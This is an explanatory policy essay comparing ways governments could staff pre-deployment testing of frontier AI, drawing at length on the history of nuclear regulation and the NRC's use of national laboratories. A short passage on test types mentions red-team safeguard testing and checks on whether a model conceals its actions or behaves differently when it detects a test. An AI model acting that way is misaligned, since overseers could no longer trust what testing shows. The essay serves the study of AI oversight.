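# In-house, separate-agency or contracted expertise: how governments can staff the testing of frontier AI

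## Three ways a state can hold technical expertise

Governments have begun to test frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Testing a model before its developer releases it, as governments often do, is called pre-deployment testing. Testers check whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, whether its safeguards hold against a determined user, and what it does when it acts on its own. How to staff this work is an open question. Nuclear regulators have faced a similar one for decades, because they have to judge complicated technology that other people built. They have obtained expertise in three ways, by employing experts, relying on a separate expert body, or buying the work from an outside laboratory.

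When a developer gives a government access to a model before release, somebody has to choose the tests, run them and interpret the results. Somebody also has to decide whether to act on the results, and that may be a different person in a different organization. In Britain the testers work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry. Developers give it early access under voluntary agreements. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026). But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach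 Needs a Second Act*. Developers also decide whether to release a model, whatever AISI's staff conclude about its dangers.

Access can also depend on a third party. In September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities had judged them secure, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit cites in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (2026). Narayan announced the reversal of this policy the following month.

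### What a test of a frontier model involves

Capability tests measure what a model can do in a dangerous field. In cyber security, testers typically put the model in a simulated network, give it a target and record how far it gets without help. In biology and chemistry, testers can't let the model build a weapon, so they use stand-ins. They ask it why a laboratory procedure failed, compare its answers with those of specialists, or measure whether novices do better at a harmless task with its help than with a search engine alone. Testers always have to infer the real danger from the stand-in, and reasonable experts can disagree about how much it shows.

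In safeguard tests, the testers act as attackers, trying to get help that the model should refuse and recording how much time and skill this takes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment evaluations. In tests of behaviour, the testers give the model a task and some tools and check whether it stays within its instructions, conceals what it has done, or acts differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

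Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, instead group model tests into benchmarks (standard question sets with scores), adversarial tests, and studies of how a model affects the people and systems around it. They add audits of the developer's governance and security, which examine the company and may need no access to the model.

Testing a frontier model takes access to the model, computing power, specialists and, for some tests, secure premises. Access is the most important and comes in degrees. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's internals, and gray-box access lies in between. Testers who want to measure a dangerous capability usually also need a version with the safeguards off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. They need computing power because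 an agent may have to make many long attempts at each task to produce a meaningful success rate. The specialists have to include engineers who can get the best performance out of a model and experts in the field being tested, such as virologists or penetration testers. Some tests need secure premises because the questions may draw on classified knowledge of weapons, a successful result may amount to instructions for misuse, and the model itself is worth stealing.

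Stein and colleagues think a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees for auditing. They describe their capacity estimates as rough first approximations.

### Designing, collecting, judging

The same researchers split every audit into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. In a biology test, developing the audit means choosing the questions and setting the score that would count as alarming. Collecting the evidence means running the model on the questions. Judging it means deciding what the score implies about the risk to the public.

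A state can divide this work among several bodies. A weapons laboratory with cleared scientists could write the questions, the developer could run them on its own servers while an official watches, and a ministry could interpret the scores. Drawing on a study of nine regulated industries, Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. They would leave many black-box tests to private evaluators under public oversight.

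Test design deserves more attention than it usually gets, because whoever picks the questions limits which dangers anyone can find later, and those who judge the results can rarely make up for an omission. Judging the results is also hard because the methods are young. In October 2026, AISI was still publishing technical guidance on gaps that appear when developers train and evaluate frontier models, as Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*.

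### In-house, separate agency, contract

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes the international safety standards for nuclear power, distinguishes two types of technical support organization (TSO) in *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* (2018). A TSO is a body that a regulator or government has designated to supply the regulator with expert analysis. A regulator here means a public body with legal power to license, inspect, order or fine. An internal TSO is a dedicated unit of the regulator, while an external TSO is a separate legal entity whose main job is to serve the regulator under a formal arrangement. Both have to keep up their expertise over the long term, so a consultant on a single job is not a TSO.

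For the choice that governments face over AI, three models are more useful than two.

In the in-house model, the state employs the testers inside the body that uses their findings. A regulator is called integrated if its own employees do most of the technical assessment behind its decisions. According to the IAEA, a regulator with an internal TSO can get answers without a tender or contract, from experts who already know how the regulator works. But an internal unit has no competitors, so it must take special care to keep its staff's knowledge current.

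In the separate-agency model, the state creates or designates a legally separate body to provide ongoing analysis for the regulator. The body's experts take no direct part in the regulator's decisions. Such bodies often do substantial research, which the IAEA regards as a costly but effective way to train experts and keep them up to date.

In the contracted model, the state buys defined work from a separate laboratory, university or company that usually has other customers. The current IAEA safety guide on organizing and staffing a regulator, GSG-12, lists government laboratories and engineering firms separately from dedicated support organizations. Its 2013 predecessor on outside experts, GSG-4, distinguishes framework contracts, which let a regulator request advice whenever it needs it, from specific contracts for each issue as it arises.

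The IAEA's external category combines the second and third of these models. It includes both France's Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety, which had 1,624 staff and a legal basis, and a support unit of the engineering company Amec Foster Wheeler, which worked for Britain's nuclear regulator under a contract framework. The figures below are from the IAEA's 2015 survey. France has since merged its institute with the regulator.

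| Country | Support organization | IAEA type | Permanent staff | Budget (million euros) | Research share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research | Internal | 205 | 90 | 55% |
| Canada | Technical Support Branch | Internal | 280 | 24 | 3–5% |
| France | Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety | External | 1,624 | 280 | 41% |
| Germany | Gesellschaft für Anlagen- und Reaktorsicherheit | External | 350 | 60 | 54% |
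| South Korea | Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety | External | 530 | 88 | 15% |
| Belgium | Bel V | External | 80 | 12 | 10% |

The IAEA classes the research office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, as internal, which is legally correct but gives little idea of who does the office's experiments. The office had about 440,000 euros for each permanent employee, compared with roughly 170,000 in France and Germany and 86,000 in Canada. Pay and accounting differ between countries, but a gap that wide suggests that the office spends much of its money elsewhere. The regulator does buy research from national laboratories, which the government owns and contractors usually run for the Department of Energy. The IAEA notes only in general terms that internal TSOs commonly draw on outside laboratories and universities.

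No one type is best on the IAEA's evidence either. *Setting up a National Technical and Scientific Support Organization* (Sneve, 2024) reports that a workshop with participants from 16 countries concluded that no single organizational model suits all circumstances.

### Separate in law, in funding, in decision

People who call an expert body "independent" may mean that it is a different legal entity from the regulator, that its money comes from somewhere else, or that the people who give the advice do not make the decision. A body can have any of these properties without the others.

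Slovenia's nuclear regulator accredits 17 organizations to write independent safety assessments, which the company that holds the nuclear licence pays for. All 17 must be commercially independent of that company, but it chooses the assessor, signs the contract and controls the scope and schedule of the work. Uršič, Prošek and Cizelj warn in *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations as an Independent Layer of Defence-in-Depth* that this arrangement might compromise the assessor's independence and credibility. The three work for one of the accredited organizations, the Jožef Stefan Institute, so they are criticizing a system in which they compete for business. To address the problem, the institute discloses the key terms of the contract in each assessment, and it takes its core funding from the national research agency. The assessors are legally separate and only advise the regulator,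 which makes the final licensing decision.

Units inside a regulator are not legally separate, but the IAEA expects the regulator to specify which unit does the technical work and which one decides. A regulator may also set up, control and direct an external TSO, in which case the legal boundary between them does little to protect the TSO's findings.

The IAEA's publications support some freedom for TSOs, though with different emphasis. The 2018 publication on TSOs calls for them to be managed as independent organizations, free to set their own objectives, methods and research. TSOs supplied much of its material, so that passage may partly be a case for their own autonomy. GSG-12 is written from the regulator's side and recommends a more modest degree of freedom. It asks the regulator to limit its control over a dedicated TSO so that the experts can pursue an investigation until they have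 a definitive answer, but it leaves the regulator fully responsible for any decision based on their advice.

AISI does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is in-house in the sense that it is part of a ministry. But a TSO exists to serve a regulator, and no British body has the power to license a frontier model, so there is no regulatory decision for AISI to advise on.

### The intelligent customer

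A government that buys its testing still needs experts of its own. Nuclear regulators call an organization that has enough of them an intelligent customer. *The "Intelligent Customer"*, published by Human Factors 101, a website on safety in hazardous industries, credits the idea to Britain's nuclear regulator. In GSG-12, the term means that a regulator's staff can spot a problem, judge whether it needs outside help, supervise the work, and understand and evaluate the result. The guide also recommends that the regulator have adequate competence in each of its core functions, however much outside help it buys.

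A ministry might pay a laboratory to test whether a new model helps with biological weapons and receive a report that it does not. An official without technical knowledge might simply accept the report. An intelligent customer would ask whether the laboratory tested a version with the safeguards off, since otherwise the low score may only reflect refusals. She would also ask how hard the testers tried to get good answers, whether they let the model use tools, and whether the developer changed the model between the test and the release. A problem on any of these points can make a reassuring result uninformative, and it takes someone who could have run the test to think of them.

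Contracting can reduce the number of specialists a government needs to employ, but the government still needs a few who are good enough to contradict the supplier, and other employers want to hire those people too.

### Speed, talent, secrecy, independence

The three models can be compared on four points where AI testing is likely to strain them.

Speed matters because test results become outdated. AISI found that two open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A cyber evaluation that takes half a year may therefore describe an ability that is already publicly available. An in-house team avoids the delay of a tender, though an existing framework contract can avoid much of it too.

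Pay and interesting work both attract technical talent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has brought top technical people into government at salaries below private-sector levels. The nuclear record offers some evidence on whether a state can keep doing that, and whether a separate agency or a laboratory would do it better.

Classified information about weapons can go only to people the state has vetted, and participants in Sneve's workshop heard that the need for clearance may deter some experts from working in the field. Developers also have secrets, and may hesitate to give a model to a contractor that works for their rivals too.

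Independence also has two sides, independence from the companies under test and independence from the ministers who receive the results. GSG-4 describes independent advice as a technical judgement that is free from commercial and financial pressure, that no other organization can direct, and that is not biased by political opinion. GSG-12 names several ways an expert body can lose its independence, including belonging to, or being too close to, an organization whose job is to promote the technology.

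## The 1974 breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. Congress created it in 1946, chiefly to manage nuclear weapons work, and gave the government a virtual monopoly on the technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and left the AEC with three duties: to continue the weapons programme, to encourage commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written for the AEC's successor as regulator, concludes that these duties were hard to separate but proved incompatible in a single agency.

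A single agency made some sense in 1954 because the monopoly had kept most knowledge of reactors inside the government. Companies that wanted to build a nuclear plant needed the AEC's help, and it offered to do research for them in its laboratories, subsidize their own research and lend them nuclear fuel free for seven years. Expertise in frontier AI, by contrast, began in private firms.

The AEC's leaders also feared regulating too much. Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, warned in 1955 that nuclear power could be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The following year a group of utilities applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie. It was a fast breeder, a type that produces more plutonium than it consumes. The AEC gave them a construction permit despite the reservations of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts who reviewed applications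 independently of the staff. The commissioners, who made the final decisions on safety, also wanted the reactor built.

### Who controlled the safety research

In the mid-1960s, utilities began ordering nuclear plants in large numbers. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent. Many of the new plants were also designed to produce between 800 and 1,100 megawatts, although operators had experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less.

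In 1969, $9 million of the AEC's $239 million for developing and regulating civilian reactors went to regulation. By 1974, regulation had $54 million out of $386 million. The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), still called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side.

Regulators need experiments to judge designs that nobody has yet operated, but at the AEC a separate part of the agency was in charge of the experiments. A director of regulation ran licensing and inspection, while a general manager ran nearly everything else, including reactor development, the laboratories and safety research. By 1974 the AEC had an office for reactor safety research, but it also reported to the general manager. Its 54 staff managed the work, and outside contractors did all the experiments, mostly in facilities that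 the AEC owned. The regulatory staff could ask for an experiment but did not control the money for it.

The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT) suffered most from this arrangement. The AEC had been planning it since the early 1960s as an experimental reactor in Idaho to study what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water. Poor management, a design change and budget cuts delayed it repeatedly. The regulatory staff and the advisory committee complained, but the AEC diverted money from LOFT and other safety research to the fast breeder, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal".

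### Would the water reach the core?

In the reactors that American utilities were buying, water carries heat away from the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, and without cooling it can melt. An emergency core cooling system is designed to pump in replacement water before that happens.

Leeper (1973), who was president of the Aerojet Nuclear Company in Idaho Falls, described the sequence. The fuel first heats up because steam surrounds it and carries away much less heat than water does. Changes in the flow then cool it briefly, after which decay heat exceeds the remaining cooling and the temperature climbs steadily. As the pressure in the reactor falls, tanks called accumulators release water into the supply lines. Part of that water reaches the core, and the dispute was about how much.

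Whether emergency cooling would work had mattered less for smaller reactors, because engineers were confident that the containment building, the thick structure around the reactor, would keep the radioactivity in even if the core melted. But larger cores produce more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion. In October 1967, a task force led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that a meltdown was improbable but could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. Regulators could no longer treat the building as a guaranteed last barrier, so public safety came to depend heavily on a cooling system that nobody had tested at full scale.

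In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small experiments called semiscale tests to help design LOFT. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. The core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. High steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

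The model differed from a real reactor in size, design and the channels that directed the water, so the tests did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant. But they cast doubt on the method behind the AEC's assurances, because nobody had predicted the result and the AEC was licensing plants based on calculations about the same kind of accident.

The AEC tried to settle the matter quickly and quietly. It kept the results from the public for a time and withheld information from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress. Utilities were short of power and wanted faster licensing, and Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. Harold Price, the director of regulation, had set up a task force to study the problem, but the commissioners decided to publish rules before it finished. These interim acceptance criteria, issued in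 June 1971, in effect capped the heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run at lower power.

### The hearings of 1972–73

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". Other critics wanted the AEC to stop licensing plants and shut the 11 then operating. The AEC decided to hold a single public hearing on the rule, covering all plants, so that opponents could not reopen the question in every licensing case.

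The hearing began in January 1972. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), two of the leading critics of the AEC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, the participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of 18 utilities, and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups for which the Union supplied the technical expertise. The AEC appointed its own employees to the board that took the evidence. The hearing lasted 135 days, spread over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

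The AEC was defending its emergency cooling criteria against outsiders, but some people in its own laboratories also doubted them. Daniel Ford testified that he and his colleagues had not known at first that anyone inside the nuclear community shared their views. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), he was surprised by how close opinion at Oak Ridge and the reactor testing station in Idaho was to his own. As the Environmental Law Reporter (1973) summarized it, a lawsuit by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader alleged that the AEC had ignored both its advisory committee and the heads of its own research programme on emergency cooling, who thought the existing criteria were inadequate to ensure that the cooling systems could control an accident.

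Ford and Nader were both arguing a case, but Walker and Wellock, writing for the regulator, confirm the core of it. They describe laboratory scientists who shared some of the Union's reservations but not its alarmist language, and a hearing that exposed divisions among the AEC's experts over the value of the criteria. On this evidence, the scientists objected mainly that the AEC lacked enough data to be confident in emergency cooling, a view they could hold without believing that the cooling would fail.

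The regulatory staff reasonably replied that they had taken the semiscale results into account in writing the criteria, had made conservative assumptions elsewhere, and expected further work to resolve the uncertainty soon. The outcome partly supported their position. The final rule made what Walker and Wellock call small but important revisions to the interim criteria. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975) records that in May 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to close 20 reactors or reduce their power, and rejected the argument that testimony against the AEC's conclusion was reason enough to do so.

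The AEC still lost a great deal of public trust. It had hidden an awkward result and written a rule in haste, and its own scientists then questioned the rule in public. Each step was consistent with the critics' view that the AEC cared more about promoting reactors than about checking them. A stronger technical case would not have removed that suspicion, because the public had to rely on the AEC's own account of how strong the case was.

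The hearings were one of several disputes involving the AEC. The agency had lost a court case over its environmental duties and had resisted regulating the warm water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers. It had also chosen a Kansas salt mine for nuclear waste before studying the geology properly. In October 1971 its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the AEC's job was now to be a referee and that companies should fight their own political battles, but the agency was still responsible for building a breeder reactor.

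### What the Act changed

Critics of the AEC had long wanted to separate promotion from regulation, but they did not bring about the change alone. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, presumably faster, and for a single body to run energy research. Industry and the critics could therefore support the same reorganization for nearly opposite reasons. The full title of the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* gives "more efficient management" as its purpose. President Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1974, and its two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975.

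The Act abolished the AEC and gave its research, development and weapons work to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). ERDA also took over the national laboratories, as well as energy programmes from other parts of the government. In October 1977 it became part of the new Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

The Act gave the licensing and regulatory functions to a five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote nuclear power. It also set up three offices within the NRC, for reactors, for the safety and security of nuclear materials, and for research.

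Section 201 (Counsel Stack, *42 U.S.C. § 5841*) moved staff to the NRC to do research for "the purpose of confirmatory assessment". Such research independently checks an applicant's safety claims and leaves the development of new reactors to others. Under section 205 (OpenJurist, *42 USC 5845*), the head of the research office recommends the research that the NRC needs for licensing and may report directly to the commissioners.

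ERDA and other federal agencies had to cooperate with the NRC on research and give it information and access to their facilities.

Congress added the research office. Under the administration's original bill, the regulator would have relied on ERDA staff or outside contractors for its safety research, much as before. The Senate committee thought that this would leave the separation incomplete and insisted on a staff of research managers inside the regulator. It expected most of the AEC's 54 to move. The committee called this an in-house research capability, but others would still carry out the experiments. Congress was, in effect, trying to make the NRC an intelligent customer, able to choose the experiments and judge the results.

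The budget office's estimates in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) show how unequal the two agencies were. The contractor figure comes from the Senate committee.

| Fiscal year 1975 | ERDA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Government employees | 7,124 | about 1,900 |
| Budget authority | $4,193 million | about $140 million |
| Contractor employees at its own sites | about 85,000 | none |

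ERDA had nearly four times as many employees as the NRC and 30 times as much money. These figures slightly overstate its advantage, since more than a third of its budget was for weapons and other military work. The NRC planned operating costs of $125.4 million for its first year, compared with $54.4 million for the entire old regulatory division the year before. The plan included a $53 million line with no counterpart in the division's budget, which was almost certainly for safety research.

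### Why nobody divided the laboratories

Congress could have given the regulator its own laboratory, but there were several obstacles. One was ERDA's main job, which was to help make the country self-sufficient in energy by the mid-1980s. The laboratories were its best means of doing that. The Senate committee called them "an essential national resource" and wanted them to work on solar, geothermal and fossil energy as well as nuclear power.

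Safety research was also difficult to separate from the laboratories' other work. Laboratory scientists studied basic physics, new reactors and safety on the same sites and often under the same contract. In Idaho, LOFT shared a site and a prime contractor with ERDA's other projects. Moving LOFT to the regulator would have meant dividing the contractor's staff or creating a second organization alongside it.

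Building a second set of laboratories for the NRC would also have been too expensive. The AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion, while the Senate committee expected the whole reorganization to add only about $4 million a year to government spending. Congress did not intend the NRC to build its own laboratories or duplicate ERDA's research, according to *Development Of Interagency Relationships In The Regulation Of Nuclear Materials And Facilities* (1976), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

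The NRC therefore had to get a lot of its technical work from ERDA from the day it opened. It needed two reactors in Idaho, LOFT to test the computer programs that predict what happens in a loss-of-coolant accident and the power burst facility to see how fuel rods behave under abnormal conditions. It also depended on ERDA for general research and technical assistance from the national laboratories. The NRC used ERDA's computers, and its outside safety advisers could use ERDA's staff and contractors as consultants.

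The AEC's regulatory division had only one laboratory, a small facility in New Brunswick, New Jersey, that analysed samples of nuclear material. By 1976 it belonged to ERDA rather than the NRC, and GAO found that the NRC was paying it considerably more than the analysis of the NRC's samples required. The NRC agreed to work out its fair share of the funding, starting with the 1977 budget.

### An independent regulator with a dependent laboratory budget

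The NRC (2014) claimed on its blog that the United States "led the way in ensuring credible oversight" by splitting the AEC. The claim is self-serving but has some merit. Before 1975, the people who decided whether a reactor was safe enough were also responsible for the success of the reactor programme. Afterwards the NRC was the final judge on safety, and Walker and Wellock think developmental priorities were less likely to override its decisions.

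The split also dealt with the failure that had delayed LOFT. Research money now went to the regulator, so ERDA could not simply spend it on the breeder. Under an August 1975 agreement, the NRC had technical control of its LOFT experiments, designed them directly with the contractor and set their priority. ERDA assured the NRC that the reactor was dedicated to the NRC's programme.

The NRC was paying for work at a site it did not run, and ERDA still managed the contractor. ERDA could review whether an NRC project had adequate resources, to make sure that the work didn't take staff from ERDA's own research, and it remained responsible for the facility's safety. GAO warned that these powers could affect the cost, timing and aims of the NRC's research. The two agencies had already disagreed about what their agreement meant, and in December 1975 they gave up trying to write a single detailed version.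 They had no set procedure for resolving disputes. The NRC's negotiator thought the agency had got the best terms it could expect, because ERDA managed the facilities and so had the advantage in every negotiation.

GAO was reporting 14 months after the split, before LOFT had run a nuclear test, so it was describing risks. It did not find that ERDA had distorted or blocked an experiment. The hearings also weaken the simplest version of the dependency argument, because the laboratory scientists who questioned the interim criteria worked for contractors of the agency that was promoting reactors. The agency had done its damage by moving money away from safety work and holding back results. A regulator with its own research budget, its own access to the data and a few people able to interpret it can protect itself against much of that without owning the laboratory. It is still vulnerable when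 the laboratory's owner needs the same staff or equipment for something else.

The NRC has since tried to manage that exposure through contract terms, but its first serious test had little to do with laboratories. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and operators who misread the situation sharply reduced the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. The AEC, the NRC and the industry had all assumed that such an accident would most likely start with a break in a large pipe, which had been the main case in the argument over emergency cooling. Separating the regulator from the promoter had not changed that assumption. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had brought the reports together and passed on the lesson. The regulator's own staff could do that work without a reactor in Idaho, and after the accident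 the NRC set up an office to do it.

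## How the US nuclear regulator buys work from national laboratories

The NRC still buys much of its technical work from the laboratories that Congress left with the energy agency in 1974. In July 2009 it had 186 active agreements with Department of Energy laboratories, worth about $365 million, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010). Most ran for one to five years, so the annual cost was much lower. The research office held 119 of them, worth $151 million. The office that licensed new reactors held only 11, but these were worth $147 million. Utilities were applying to build reactors again, and the laboratories were helping the NRC review the applications.

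### Who runs the laboratories

The government owns a national laboratory's land, buildings and equipment, and a contractor employs the scientists and manages the work. The AEC invented this kind of contract to get the best research out of its laboratories, according to *DOE Orders* (2007), a draft white paper on the Department of Energy's rules for the laboratories. The contractors include universities, non-profit institutes and companies. Battelle, a non-profit, runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia National Laboratories, whose main work is on nuclear weapons. When the NRC places a project at Sandia, the NRC pays for it, the Department of Energy oversees the site, and Honeywell's subsidiary employs the people who do it.

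Nearly all of these laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, an agency may sponsor an FFRDC to meet a special long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. Each sponsorship agreement can last up to five years, and the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center before renewing.

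A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) can see government data, and other companies' confidential data, that an ordinary contractor cannot. In return, it must act in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies, or bid against them for ordinary federal contracts. It may work for other agencies if its sponsoring agreement allows this, which is how the NRC can pay for work at laboratories sponsored by the Energy Department.

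### One job, from question to decision

Suppose a fuel manufacturer asks the NRC to approve a method for predicting how a new kind of cladding (the metal tube around the fuel) behaves when a reactor loses its cooling water. The NRC's reviewers can check the company's reasoning themselves, but they also want independent tests of the metal.

The NRC places work with the laboratories under Management Directive 11.7 (NRC, 2017). The office that needs the tests picks an employee with the right technical skills to manage the project. The project manager writes down what the NRC needs to find out and considers who could do the work, including the NRC's own staff, commercial firms and the laboratories. If the job will cost $1 million or more, a group of senior officials has to approve it.

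If she wants a laboratory to do the work, she has to justify the choice in writing on at least one of six grounds, such as rare skills, special equipment or knowledge from earlier projects. She would probably cite the equipment, because radioactive cladding needs shielded rooms that few companies have. She normally also has to confirm that the job would not put the laboratory in direct competition with private firms, because the Energy Department refuses such work.

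She then drafts the statement of work, which sets out the tasks, reports and deadlines. For the cladding, she might specify the alloys, the temperatures and the number of samples. She may ask the laboratory's scientists about methods and equipment beforehand, but only the NRC may write the document. For jobs of $150,000 or more, she also estimates the cost without telling the laboratory her figure, so that the NRC can compare it with the laboratory's price.

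A contracting officer, who handles the legal and financial side, sends the laboratory the request. The laboratory replies with a technical plan, a price and a list of related work for other customers, usually going back five years. If there is a conflict of interest, the NRC can ask the laboratory to drop the other work, or it can move its own project elsewhere. In extraordinary circumstances, it can waive the conflict. The project manager judges the plan, the contracting officer negotiates, and both agencies sign an interagency agreement.

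Once the work starts, the laboratory reports every month on progress and spending, and the project manager records whether the results arrived on time and were good enough. The manager can approve a test design or shift effort between tasks, but only in writing. She can't add new work without changing the agreement, and she can't manage the laboratory's employees as her own.

The laboratory may deliver test data, a technical report for the NRC to publish, or draft text for a safety evaluation, the document in which NRC staff explain their findings on an application. If the tests contradict the manufacturer's method, the staff might ask for more evidence, limit the conditions in which the company may use the method, or reject it. The staff make this decision, and the NRC remains accountable for it. But a laboratory that drafts part of the safety evaluation is close to making the judgement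 as well as supplying the evidence, and only a reviewer who understands the tests can tell whether the draft concludes more than they support.

### Computer codes

Some of what the NRC buys outlasts any single agreement. Its staff use computer programs, called codes, to check applicants' calculations about accidents that nobody can stage at full scale. The NRC pays for many of these codes, but laboratory employees write and correct them. Sandia maintains MELCOR, which simulates a melting core and the release of radioactive material. Idaho National Laboratory maintains SAPHIRE, which calculates the probability that combinations of equipment failures and human errors will lead to core damage. Sandia also did much of the analysis for the NRC's two best-known later studies of severe accidents, a 1990 assessment of five plants and the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses of 2012.

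A code needs constant attention because a new fuel or reactor design may behave in ways that its equations don't cover. The people who wrote the code know its weak points, so moving the work elsewhere means paying someone else to learn them. The directive allows the NRC to return to the same laboratory for this reason, but warns staff not to do so without checking whether a commercial firm could take over.

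The laboratory that developed an accident code knows it best but is the wrong one to review it. The NRC gives this as its example of impaired objectivity and regards this type of conflict as the hardest to remove. To get an independent opinion, it needs a second laboratory or employees who can analyze the code in detail themselves. An AI testing body that pays a contractor to build and maintain its test software would have the same problem.

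### Yucca Mountain and a laboratory of the NRC's own

The arrangement creates a conflict of interest when the Energy Department itself wants a licence. The department planned to bury the country's most radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the NRC had to decide whether to allow it. Because the department's laboratories were working on the project, the NRC could hardly rely on them to check it. In 1987 the NRC set up its own FFRDC, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, at Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit in San Antonio, Texas.

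The centre worked for the NRC for about two decades before the department applied for a licence. Its staff studied earthquakes, volcanic activity, groundwater and the corrosion of waste containers. They also worked with NRC staff to build a computer model of how radioactive material might eventually escape from the repository, so the NRC did not have to depend on the department's model when the application came.

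The department applied in 2008. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, and the NRC stopped its review the following year. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered it to resume with the money it had left, and the staff finished their safety evaluation in January 2015. They found that the design met the NRC's requirements for safety after the repository closes, but they did not recommend allowing construction, partly because the department lacked some of the land and water rights it needed.

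The centre was created to work on high-level waste, for which Congress gave the NRC no money in 2025 or 2026. The NRC requested none for 2027 in its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. The 2017 directive still listed Southwest Research Institute's FFRDC among the suppliers that staff should consider for any project, so the centre could take on other work. Having the NRC as its sponsor made the centre independent of the applicant, but also left it exposed when the government gave up on the programme it was created for. FFRDCs have since come up in proposals for AI testing.

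### What the laboratories add

The laboratories can take on work that the NRC would find hard to staff permanently. Pacific Northwest has helped with environmental reviews of applications to extend reactor licences. The NRC has placed a separate order for each task under an umbrella agreement that dates from 1997. Without this help, it would have to recruit ecologists and hydrologists when many applications arrived and find them other work when few did.

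The laboratories also have facilities that a regulator could not easily justify building. The emergency cooling rule that came out of the 1972–73 hearings limits how much cladding may oxidize in an accident. Argonne National Laboratory later tested cladding for the NRC, including pieces of fuel rods that had been in power reactors. In 2008 it reported that hydrogen absorbed during normal operation could make the cladding brittle before oxidation reached the limit. The NRC proposed a new rule in 2014, based largely on this work. If the NRC had only been able to read the manufacturers' papers, it would have found it much harder to show that its own rule was too weak.

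Weapons laboratories already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and the NRC uses them for sensitive work too. Its security office had ten laboratory agreements in 2009, worth $9.4 million.

### Other customers, and slow contracts

The laboratories that work for the NRC also work for the department that promotes nuclear power, and often for the industry. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General examined 37 agreements and found a potential conflict of interest in six. The NRC had resolved three of these and waived the other three, and the office was satisfied that the NRC had followed its rules.

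In May 2025 President Trump ordered the energy secretary to revise the procedures of the Energy Department and its laboratories to "significantly expedite the review, approval, and deployment of advanced reactors", according to the department's technical standard *DOE-STD-1271-2025* (2025). A laboratory could now help the department approve a reactor quickly and later help the NRC judge whether a commercial version is safe. New guidance lets NRC staff observe, ask questions and comment while the Energy and Defense departments conduct their own safety reviews, according to *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026). This gives the NRC an early look at the evidence, but it may also make it harder for the staff to reach a different conclusion when the same design comes to them.

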